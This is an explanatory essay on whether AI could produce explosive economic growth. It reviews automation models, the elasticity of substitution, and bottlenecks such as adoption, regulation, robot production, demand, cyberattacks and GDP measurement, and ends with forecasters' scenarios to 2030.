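When productivity grows quickly in some activities and slowly in others, the slow ones become relatively expensive, and they absorb a growing share of spending if people can't do without them. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. Activities whose productivity grows quickly can shrink as a share of the economy. Agriculture once made up most of the economy in many countries, but after enormous gains in productivity it accounts for only 1 or 2 per cent of American GDP, so doubling farm productivity again would add very little to the total.

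Overall growth is an average of growth across activities, weighted by their shares of spending, so it falls as spending shifts towards the slow-growing ones. Suppose two activities each take half of spending, and productivity rises by 10 per cent a year in one and 1 per cent in the other. The average is 5.5 per cent. Once the fast activity's share has fallen to a tenth, the average is 1.9 per cent, even though neither activity has slowed.

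Computers have begun to follow the same pattern. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, even as their number and power kept growing. Prices fell faster than use increased, as we would expect if σ is below 1. But Barnett points out that textiles became a larger part of the British economy during the Industrial Revolution, even though spinning machines and power looms made cloth cheap.

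### What automation has contributed since 1950

When machines improve quickly but the tasks they do keep shrinking in importance, growth can continue only if machines keep taking on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of the growth in American TFP this explains.

In their model, the moment of automation itself adds nothing. A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker, so its costs are the same on the day before and the day after. The gain comes later, because the machine goes on improving faster than the worker would have. This gives an equation for TFP growth:

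TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers growth from every source other than better machines, including people getting better at their tasks. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital's share averaged 35 per cent. The calculation also needed the rate at which machines had taken over tasks, for which no statistics exist.

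Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure automation. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 tasks that the sector had always needed and that people could in principle do. They then asked how far firms had automated each task at various dates, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

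As people concentrate on fewer tasks, more labour goes into each one. With σ at 0.3, this alone would have raised the effective productivity of labour by 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent a year. The actual increase was 2.3 per cent, so the baseline was about −0.1 per cent and better machines must account for all of the TFP growth. Because machines count for only 35 per cent of the total, they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

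The "at least" depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks that use a lot of labour. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are easy for machines, while tasks people do without thinking, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for them.

They then calculated how much TFP would have grown if machines had improved as they did, but firms had not been able to use them for any task that people still did in 1950. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth since then would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, so further improvements would have added very little to growth. In a similar calculation for individual industries, starting in 1987,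 the loss was 20 per cent for computer manufacturing and about half for retail, software and cars.

These numbers depend heavily on σ and the automation rate. With σ at 0.1, the loss since 1950 falls from 87 to 57 per cent, and with σ at 0.5 it rises to 134 per cent, meaning that productivity would have declined. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case, but the guaranteed loss would be tiny. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how consistent the answers are. Consistent answers could still be wrong by a factor of two, and nobody has an independent count of tasks to check them against.

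The results have also changed between drafts. In the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people and other sources of productivity combined. In the March version, machines in every sector improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people.

### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They call this loop a flywheel, and it makes growth speed up in both of their scenarios.

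In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would be if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

Long-run growth in this scenario depends on whether the last few tasks are automated. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually sinks to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In a middle case, the share of human tasks approaches zero but never reaches it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so economic data could look the same until then whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation. The results of an earlier version were similar. Infinite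 income was about two centuries away even with full automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February.

In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved faster than people, by at least 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides that Jones presented in May have slightly different numbers, including growth of 13 per cent in 2040.

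The dates in the fast scenario matter less than its general shape. The simulation begins in 2020, and the American economy has not sustained growth of 4 per cent or more since then. If machines everywhere began to improve at the computer industry's pace today, the rest of the path would presumably come several years later than in the simulation.

The difference between the scenarios comes down to how strongly the flywheel feeds back on itself. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

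feedback = (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Growth eventually explodes if the feedback is above 1. In the historical scenario, with improvement of 0.5 per cent, an automation rate of 1.7 per cent and output growth of 3 per cent, the feedback is just under 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 per cent, it is about 2. Because the historical scenario is close to the threshold, the uncertain inputs matter a great deal. Halving its automation rate alone would reduce the feedback to only about 0.6. If σ were 0.5 instead, the feedback would be about 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even without a break from the past.

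### What economists know about σ

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. The estimates average 0.9, but part of that comes from publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour certain results, and part from choices of method, such as comparing whole countries. Correcting for these problems lowers the average to 0.3. Two recent studies cited by Jones and Tonetti find higher values, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

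These estimates measure the elasticity between capital and labour, not between tasks. When wages rise, firms do relatively less of the tasks that need a lot of labour and automate some of them. The estimates reflect both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ in their model. That supports a value below 1 but doesn't show whether it is 0.3 or 0.6, and the first table shows how much that difference matters.

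Barnett argues for an elasticity above 1 using different evidence. A review of 682 estimates found that the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers was mostly between 1 and 3, and perhaps around 4 after correcting for bias. Barnett also notes that American GDP fell by only about 9 per cent in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers suddenly began working from home. GDP might have fallen further if remote work had been a poor substitute for on-site work.

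Neither comparison is close enough to be strong evidence. A university graduate can stack shelves if necessary, but an AI system without a robot cannot, so substitution may look easier between kinds of workers than between kinds of tasks. In the pandemic, the work that moved online was the easiest to move. Nurses, drivers and warehouse staff mostly kept working in person, so the pandemic did not show how the country would manage without them. Government payments also supported spending.

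An elasticity measured from small changes may not hold for very large ones either. For example, customers might readily switch between accounting and building, while both kinds of firm need some people on site. When remote work first becomes cheap, customers buy more accounting, and output grows quickly. Eventually even the accounting firms run short of people to do the in-person work, and substitution becomes much harder than one would expect from the early data.

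The elasticity between capital and labour could also rise over time. If AI learned to do every task that people do, machines would become perfect substitutes for workers in the economy as a whole, even if each task remained just as necessary. Past estimates can therefore help predict how much a missing task would limit output, but not how many tasks will still need people in 2040.

### Aiming at the bottlenecks

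Much of the criticism of Jones and Tonetti is that AI might change things their model holds fixed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to an earlier version, in which output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040, but its points also apply to the March version.

Coey argues that research would go where it is most valuable. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises the productivity of machines by the same proportion in every task. In reality, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes very expensive, so inventors have a strong reason to work on it. Leaving out this incentive is a serious omission, but firms have spent two centuries trying to save on their most expensive labour, and the historical automation rate already includes their successes. The objection would change the forecast much only if AI made it easier than before to aim research at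 bottlenecks.

The last tasks might also take the longest to automate, even if machines can eventually do them all. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines learn tasks from data, and the share of tasks left to people falls ever more slowly. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, it might go from 20 to 10 per cent in ten years, then take twenty years to reach 5 per cent and another forty to reach 2.5 per cent. The market in this model generally collects the wrong mix of data, so a planner could improve on it by changing which tasks the data covers. This lends Coey's argument some support. With growing capital, the model still produces explosive growth in the long run.

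Coey also suggests treating AI as additional workers. AI already seems to be roughly that in software engineering, and more such workers would help wherever AI can do the task. But Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people perfectly within a task, so calling the machines workers changes how fast their numbers can grow, not which tasks they can do. Even a billion digital engineers would not ease a shortage of electricians. The existing evidence is against assuming that digital workers can replace every kind of labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that this would require an elasticity far above current estimates. Those estimates come from older machines, though, so they are weaker evidence against future AI being able to do this.

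People might also become better at the bottleneck tasks by using AI. A nurse who spends less time searching for the right treatment can look after more patients. In the model, people improve by only 0.5 per cent a year. If some tasks always need people, the whole economy eventually grows at that rate. If AI raised the rate to 3 per cent, the economy would eventually grow at 3 per cent instead.

Coey's broadest objection is that data from past decades may be a poor guide to the next few, because the last three to five years brought important news about AI. The model assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find as they have in the past, with β at about 3, but AI might lower β by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. The model also has no separate stock of ideas about AI, so AI can't improve itself faster than everything else improves. Jones and Tonetti's second scenario partly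 answers this objection by letting every machine improve like a computer, but it keeps the same equation for research. Coey concedes that the evidence for a change is still anecdotal and that extensions to a model are far easier to propose than to build.

### When can robots do the rest?

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, argued in July 2026 that even the fast scenario is too slow. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with the 13 per cent in Jones's slides.

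Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades, including sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever of those tasks matter for growth. The main evidence for this prediction is a chart by METR, a group that tests AI models, which shows rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. McCluskey thinks the same trend will extend to physical work because robot software can now learn new skills and mainly needs more data and computing power, and because the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

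This disagreement is less about economics than it seems. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines can do every task, so if capable robots arrived by McCluskey's date, growth would be far faster there too. But the tests behind the METR chart mostly involve computer work, and Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that progress on them carries over to physical work such as wiring a building. A robot must also be cheap and reliable enough for a builder to prefer it to an electrician, which is harder than doing the job once.

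McCluskey's further claim, that σ ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human labour, goes too far. If energy became the scarce input, the difficulty of doing without it would still limit output. An energy shortage might ease much sooner than a labour shortage, though, because machines can build power stations but can't enlarge the human workforce.

How much the tasks left to people slow growth also depends on whether the economy needs those tasks. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. If computing power can eventually do all valuable work, the economy automates every bottleneck, and people may keep some supplementary tasks without slowing growth. Professional football might be one of these tasks. People could always prefer human players, but a fixed number of matches need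 not limit how many houses or medicines the economy produces. In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, every task is essential, so a fixed number of matches would eventually hold back the whole economy.

Restrepo's conclusion depends on machines being able to do the essential physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that if even one such task cannot be automated at any cost, the economy will still need people to do it, however much computing power it has. AI's ability to do more on-screen jobs is therefore little evidence that the weak links are disappearing. Cheap robots that could wire buildings and care for patients without supervision would be much stronger evidence.

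## What else could slow growth if machines can do the work?

Once a robot can wire a building, someone still has to manufacture it in large numbers, a builder has to buy it, the city has to allow it on the site, and customers have to want more buildings. Moll and Imas expect steps like these to hold growth back, even though they think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They accept that a textbook growth model can turn such AI into double-digit growth. But they argue that growth above 10 per cent a year within 10 to 15 years would require five things to be true at once:

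1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Spending on automated goods depends on the weak links described in the previous section, and automated research depends on the feedback loops discussed before that. The other conditions depend more on how firms, customers and governments respond.

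A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance, all five would hold only 17 per cent of the time. But these conditions aren't independent, because AI that automated research would also help to develop robots, and fast automation would give firms more reason to invest. Explosive research also isn't strictly necessary, because machines that build more machines could produce fast growth with today's technology if they were cheap enough. The list is more useful as a set of reasons why fast growth could be delayed, which is mainly what Moll and Imas claim. They take no position on the economy of 2080 or 2100.

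### How long adoption takes

Electricity took nearly forty years to overtake steam in the American economy. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households. Firms have started using AI much faster, but often only in small ways. In a survey quoted in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, 88 per cent of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only about a third had begun to scale it up.

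History therefore makes a delay of 30 to 40 years plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at a similar figure as the slowest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. They reason that even if full automation took ten billion times as much computing power, better hardware and software would close the gap within that time. Whether such a delay prevents explosive growth depends on how much output eventually rises:

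| Total rise in output | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 12% |
| 10,000-fold | 151% | 58% | 26% |

These averages don't show when growth speeds up. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of today's tasks every year, σ is 0.5, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With practically unlimited machines, output quadruples each time the share of tasks done by humans halves. The first halving takes 50 years, so growth averages 2.8 per cent a year. The second takes 25 years, which raises average growth to 5.7 per cent, and the third takes 12.5 years, which raises it to almost 12 per cent. Slow but steady automation therefore delays fast growth but does not prevent it. However, if the last tasks are the hardest to automate and every halving takes 25 years, growth stays at 5.7 per cent.

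In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that AI could spread faster than earlier machines. Those machines automated small parts of production and required expensive changes everywhere else, whereas AI that can do everything a person does could take over a whole job at once. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". In some jobs, for example, AI might have to learn as slowly as a human apprentice, because the necessary data comes only from doing the work. The two did not settle how long that would take, but developers can copy a trained system, so the delay would occur once per job rather than once per worker.

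New methods also have to spread between firms. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study in which Teresa Fort and colleagues examined more than forty years of data on firms' research, patents and growth. Firms produced at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and ideas still helped them grow, but other trends slowed growth at all firms. Possible causes include a slower spread of methods from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth, and large companies using political connections to hold off competitors. If this is right, many more ideas from AI would raise growth less than the research models imply. However, the study relies on patents, and an invention patented today may be less important than one patented in 1980.

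A gap between leading and ordinary firms lowers growth only while it is widening. If ordinary firms are always ten years behind the leaders, they are poorer but grow just as fast.

### Permission

Governments can restrict the development or use of AI, but restrictions on development are probably harder to maintain. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the largest training runs need so much hardware that governments could monitor them for some time. But Besiroglu estimated that training costs were falling by about 60 per cent a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to protect its lead in the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled both out from the 1780s onwards, and the government repealed the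 bans in the 1840s.

Cheap training does much less to weaken rules about how AI is used. Clancy's examples include clinical trials, planning permission, environmental reviews, and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. A hospital can't secretly replace its surgeons with unlicensed machines, however little the software costs. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it. That comparison fits the race to develop AI better than its everyday use, because a country could build AI for its armed forces while keeping it out of courtrooms.

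There is no good estimate of how many years regulation would delay faster growth. A five-year approval process delays each product by five years, but a law that indefinitely reserves a task for people keeps limiting output, in the same way as a task machines cannot do.

### Robots, power stations and land

Even a perfect robot would take years to produce in sufficient numbers. Suppose factories built a million robots in the first year, each able to replace one worker. If production then doubled every year, the total would match the American workforce of 165 million in seven to eight years. If production grew by 30 per cent a year, reaching that total would take fifteen years. Developing the robots could take longer than building them. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* notes that forecasts of explosive growth tend to assume that more intelligence will solve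 robotics, although progress may depend on real-world experiments.

Delays in construction can also reduce the growth rate itself. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which investment responds gradually to savings. If growth would be g₀ without a delay and the average delay is T years, the actual growth rate g is the solution to:

T × g² + g = g₀

| Average delay | Economy that would otherwise grow at 3% | Economy that would otherwise grow at 30% |
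|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9% | 24% |
| 3 years | 2.8% | 19% |
| 5 years | 2.6% | 16% |
| 10 years | 2.4% | 13% |

A five-year delay between investing and getting new machines hardly matters today, but it would almost halve growth in an explosive economy, because each year's new machines would be paid for by the much smaller savings of five years earlier. Growth would stay lower until people found ways to build faster. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the effect of delays of a few years as minor, but their own equations give a substantial reduction. They also point out that growth of 30 per cent a year would be about twice China's peak of around 15 per cent.

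Land and energy seem less likely to prevent a burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that buildings and cities cover only 1.5 per cent of habitable land. If land and energy use grew by 30 per cent a year along with output, the land would run out in about 16 years and the energy in about 26. Practical limits would arrive sooner, because reaching these physical limits would mean building over every farm and forest. Land and energy would eventually put a permanent limit on the size of the economy, but it could grow several times larger first.

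Clancy also suggested that rare earth metals might run short. Besiroglu replied that a material could stop explosive growth only if it were vital, had no substitute even with much better technology, and were so scarce that great effort could not increase its supply tenfold. He doubted that anyone had shown this for any material.

Some research also takes time regardless of budget. Crops have to grow, and doctors have to wait to see whether a treatment works. Besiroglu replied that researchers could run many experiments at once, design them better, and replace some with simulations. Testing a hundred rocket designs at the same time could save years. Running experiments in parallel helps less when one result determines what to try next, and it can't shorten the time needed to observe a drug's side effects over ten years.

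### Who would buy it all?

Imas's essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, in the newsletter Ghosts of Electricity, illustrates the problem of demand with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. If machines take over only the fishing, the workers can all pick coconuts, but if machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing and can't buy food. The owners already eat as much as they want, so most of the machines stand idle and output falls.

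In a numerical version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20. When labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent, GDP falls from 100 to 52, even though the economy could produce far more. Normally, lower interest rates would encourage firms to borrow the owners' savings and invest them. But to keep GDP at 100 in a version with investment, firms would have to raise investment from 15 to more than 50 per cent of output, and they have little reason to do so if they expect few customers.

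Imas doubts that AI will make the economy shrink. Labour's share of income would probably fall more gradually, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably respond before output collapsed, for example by giving everyone a stake in a national investment fund. Weak demand could still push growth towards the low end of forecasts.

A shortage of spending is usually temporary because central banks and governments can support demand, as Samuel Hammond notes in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). The delay can still be long. Wartime orders quickly put American factories back to work after the Depression, but many had stood idle for much of a decade. Growth could also slow permanently because people had enough. Hammond observes that even a collector with more cars than anyone could drive has only 24 hours in a day. Slow growth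 would hardly be a problem if everyone had enough.

### Losses from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks would change a growth forecast only if they became far more damaging than most estimates suggest. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) cites an estimate that annual costs worldwide will rise by $100 billion, or 20 per cent. The extra $100 billion is about 0.1 per cent of world output. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports experts' estimates of the damage if the ability to make AI-enabled programs that spread between computers by themselves became widely available. The median estimate of expected damage was tens of billions of dollars a year.

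A follow-up post, Marginal Revolution's *Numbers, numbers, numbers* (2026), argues that total cyber costs might roughly double by 2030, because forecasters expect spending on cyber insurance to almost double. If costs are now about $500 billion a year, as the earlier estimate implies, doubling them would reduce annual growth by a little over 0.1 percentage points until 2030. To keep growth at 9 per cent instead of 10, annual cyber costs would have to rise by about 1 per cent of output, or roughly $1 trillion, every year.

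Evidence from the industry is mixed. Recamara (2026) reports in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* that cyber insurance is getting cheaper. But Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security firms cannot keep up with demand. Average losses are also a poor guide to the damage from a rare attack that shuts down a power grid or payment system for weeks. The larger effect on growth might come after such an attack, if firms and governments kept AI out of important systems for years.

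### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine reasons why explosive growth might not follow even if AI could do most or all work. They use "unlikely" to mean a probability of 10 to 33 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 10 per cent.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The gains would make restrictions hard to maintain |
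| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Output could rise a hundredfold first |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | It would probably take 40 years at most |
| AI does not reliably do what people intend | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Statisticians would adapt |
| Research becomes much harder | Very unlikely | More AI workers could still raise output |
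| People prefer human-made goods and services | Very unlikely | This probably applies to only 5 to 10% of tasks |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace workers in general |
| Physical laws limit output | Very unlikely | The economy is still far from those limits |

Each of the nine objections probably fails, but there is still a serious chance that at least one succeeds. If they were independent, the chance that all nine fail would be between 9 and 57 per cent, depending on where in each range the true probability lies. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because very capable AI would help to overcome many obstacles at once. This makes it more likely that all nine fail, and helps to explain why Erdil and Besiroglu still give explosive growth this century about even odds.

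This conclusion conflicts less with Moll and Imas's than it appears to, because a twenty-year delay would prevent growth above 10 per cent by 2040 but hardly affect a forecast for the whole century. Adoption and construction, the obstacles with the best evidence, would mostly delay faster growth rather than prevent it.

### The incentive to remove obstacles

Erdil and Besiroglu's most general reply is that enormous gains would give people a strong incentive to remove whatever stands in the way. A country that banned a technology that could multiply its output tenfold would fall behind its rivals, economically and militarily. Investors would pay a great deal for a way around a shortage that held back the whole economy. The smuggling of English machinery shows that people with such incentives can get around even a determined government.

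But the people who would gain from a change often don't get to decide whether it happens. Hammond notes that migrants from poor countries to the United States immediately close 40 per cent or more of the wage gap with American-born workers. Letting more people move would therefore produce very large gains with no new technology, yet rich countries have restricted migration for generations. Licensed professionals and homeowners may also resist changes that would make the country richer but leave them worse off.

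Clancy adds that rising wages have encouraged firms to automate for over a century without speeding up growth. The argument can also become circular, because AI must already be very productive to create pressure for reform but may need the reforms to become that productive. The incentive argument is most convincing for obstacles that one company or country can remove on its own by spending money. It is weaker for obstacles that require political agreement, and it doesn't apply to waiting times that nobody can shorten.

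### Gains that GDP would miss

Measured growth could also stay low because GDP omits much of what people gain. GDP values a product at its price, which may be far below its worth to the buyer. If someone would pay $50,000 for a drug that costs $10, GDP includes only the $10 and omits the other $49,990, which economists call consumer surplus.

Adair Turner gives an extreme example in a 2025 article for Project Syndicate. He imagines that by 2070 AI has helped to invent a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health, and that automated factories make it for almost nothing. The drug would transform human life but add almost nothing to GDP. Turner also says that a medicine's contribution to GDP collapses when its patent expires and its price falls. Its share of spending does collapse, but real GDP does not fall just because the same number of pills costs less. Further increases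 in production then add less to real GDP growth, as in farming, because the product has a smaller weight in the total. Imas gives the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s.

Growth is also hard to measure when it comes from new and better products. Korinek told Understanding AI that much of the growth from very advanced AI would consist of quality improvements and new goods, not larger quantities. Statisticians have to estimate how much better a product is, and they can take years to include new ones, as they did with electric cars. Measures of AI's own growth depend heavily on how they adjust for quality. *Import AI 459* (Clark, 2026) describes research estimating that the American AI economy grows by 2,000 per cent a year after adjusting for quality. Spending on computing power grew by about 140 per cent a year between 2023 and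 2025, according to figures in *Import AI*. Most of the difference reflects the falling cost of a given level of AI performance, and twenty times the performance isn't necessarily worth twenty times as much to the people using it.

Past errors in measuring growth have been too small to hide explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014, and other estimates that reach a few tenths of a point. They also note that GDP revisions show no consistent bias. But revisions can't reveal gains that every version leaves out, and free services could become a much larger part of life. Mismeasurement might make 5 per cent growth look like 4 per cent. It could hide a much larger improvement only if most of the gains resembled Turner's drug.

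GDP can also rise faster than welfare. Turner points out that GDP doesn't subtract the harm from AI-driven scams or political polarisation. If two opposing law firms both buy better AI, their clients may be no better off, and the same is true of rival advertisers. Imas adds that most people could become worse off while total output grew, if they lost their wages and received nothing in return. Some welfare gains, meanwhile, add little to GDP. A cure that costs almost nothing may improve millions of lives, but it creates little income for governments to tax or companies to pay out as dividends.

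## What do forecasters expect, and what do the data show so far?

Slow adoption and construction matter most for forecasts of the next few years, and those forecasts differ widely. Korinek and colleagues describe three paths for the American economy to 2030, when annual growth is 2.4 per cent on the slowest path and 15.4 per cent on the fastest.

The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, a company that sells AI, and some of the paper's figures come from data on how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. The three paths are scenarios, not predictions, and the paper assigns them no probabilities.

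### From tasks to GDP

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62 per cent of American workers, and AI can speed up or take over their tasks. The other group includes electricians, cooks and drivers, whose work AI does not affect directly before 2030.

AI's effect on TFP depends on how much work AI can affect (m), how much of that work people actually do with AI (d), and how much more productive AI makes it (a, measured in logarithms). To a close approximation:

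rise in TFP = labour's share of income × m × d × a

In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of the economy's work by 2030, and people use it for 40 per cent of that. It raises productivity on those tasks by 57 per cent (0.45 in logarithms). Labour's share is 60 per cent, so TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 per cent, because firms also invest in the computers and other capital that do the automated work.

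| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
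| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the economy in the model would grow at 2 per cent a year, with unemployment at 3.8 per cent. In the modest scenario, AI adds about as much to the economy by 2030 as ten months of ordinary growth would.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Data on the use of Claude suggest that AI can affect 14 per cent of the economy's work, and Korinek and colleagues assume that people use it for a tenth of that. AI is therefore used in about 1.4 per cent of all work today. That share would have to triple by the start of 2030 to reach the modest scenario and grow 21-fold to reach the extreme one. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

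The effects on workers also differ greatly. In the substantial scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is almost the same as without AI, and pay elsewhere is 5.9 per cent higher. In the extreme scenario, more than a fifth of cognitive jobs disappear, and nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, while other workers earn 34 per cent more because their labour has become scarce. Total labour income hardly changes, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

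The 15 per cent growth in the extreme scenario would be temporary. If AI did all cognitive work, with the productivity gains that this scenario assumes for 2030, the model's equations imply that output would be less than two and a half times its level without AI. Growth could stay in double digits for a few years while AI took over the remaining cognitive work, but would then slow unless AI kept improving, learned to do physical work or greatly sped up research.

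### Which assumption matters most

Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the three inputs to the productivity formula rise by similar amounts: *m* by a factor of 2.5, *d* by a factor of 3 and *a* by a factor of 2.7. But GDP also depends on how much capital firms install, which depends mainly on how much work machines take over.

The next table starts from the extreme scenario and lowers one assumption at a time to its modest value. The figures come from the model's equations for the case where displaced workers find new jobs immediately. That assumption raises the GDP gain in the extreme scenario from 32 to 43 per cent.

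| Assumption lowered to its modest value | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| None | +43% |
| Productivity gain on each task | +31% |
| Automation and new human tasks | +24% |
| Work that AI can affect | +14% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | +12% |

The amount of work that AI does therefore accounts for most of the spread. If AI could affect only 20 per cent of work and people used it for only a fifth of that, GDP would rise by less than 5 per cent, even if AI more than doubled productivity on every task it was used for. Adoption matters slightly more than ability in this comparison, but the two are hard to separate because firms will use AI more as it gets better.

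The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same formula and got an estimate slightly below the modest scenario's 1.6 per cent. A Richmond Fed article quotes his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks that current AI models are meant to do. The gap between his estimate and the extreme scenario comes mainly from different assumptions about how much work AI will do and how much it will improve that work.

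### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback loops described earlier and rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Including either could raise projected growth. The model also leaves out financial crises, government restrictions and a shortage of customers, any of which could lower it. It does not count the spending on data centres that has already raised GDP.

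Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the paper, reports criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show. More than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others doubted that employment in the affected occupations would shrink at all.

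Some of these criticisms suggest that the range is too low and others that it is too high, so together they give no reason to shift the whole range up or down. They do show that growth could be slower than in the modest scenario or faster than in the extreme one.

### What the American public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new kind of job. They didn't ask people to forecast GDP, but used the model to turn the answers into economic forecasts.

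About a quarter of respondents said AI could already build and maintain a software product, and 52 per cent expected that by 2030 it would be able to run a small online business without employees. Opinion was most divided on scientific discovery, with 39 per cent expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40 per cent saying it never would.

In the median answers, AI can do six of the eight tasks by 2030, people use it for 40 per cent of the work it can do, and it cuts the time that work takes by about a third. When the model is run on respondents' answers, the median GDP gain by 2030 is 8.6 per cent and median growth is 5.3 per cent a year, very close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the implied growth rate is between 3 and 10 per cent a year.

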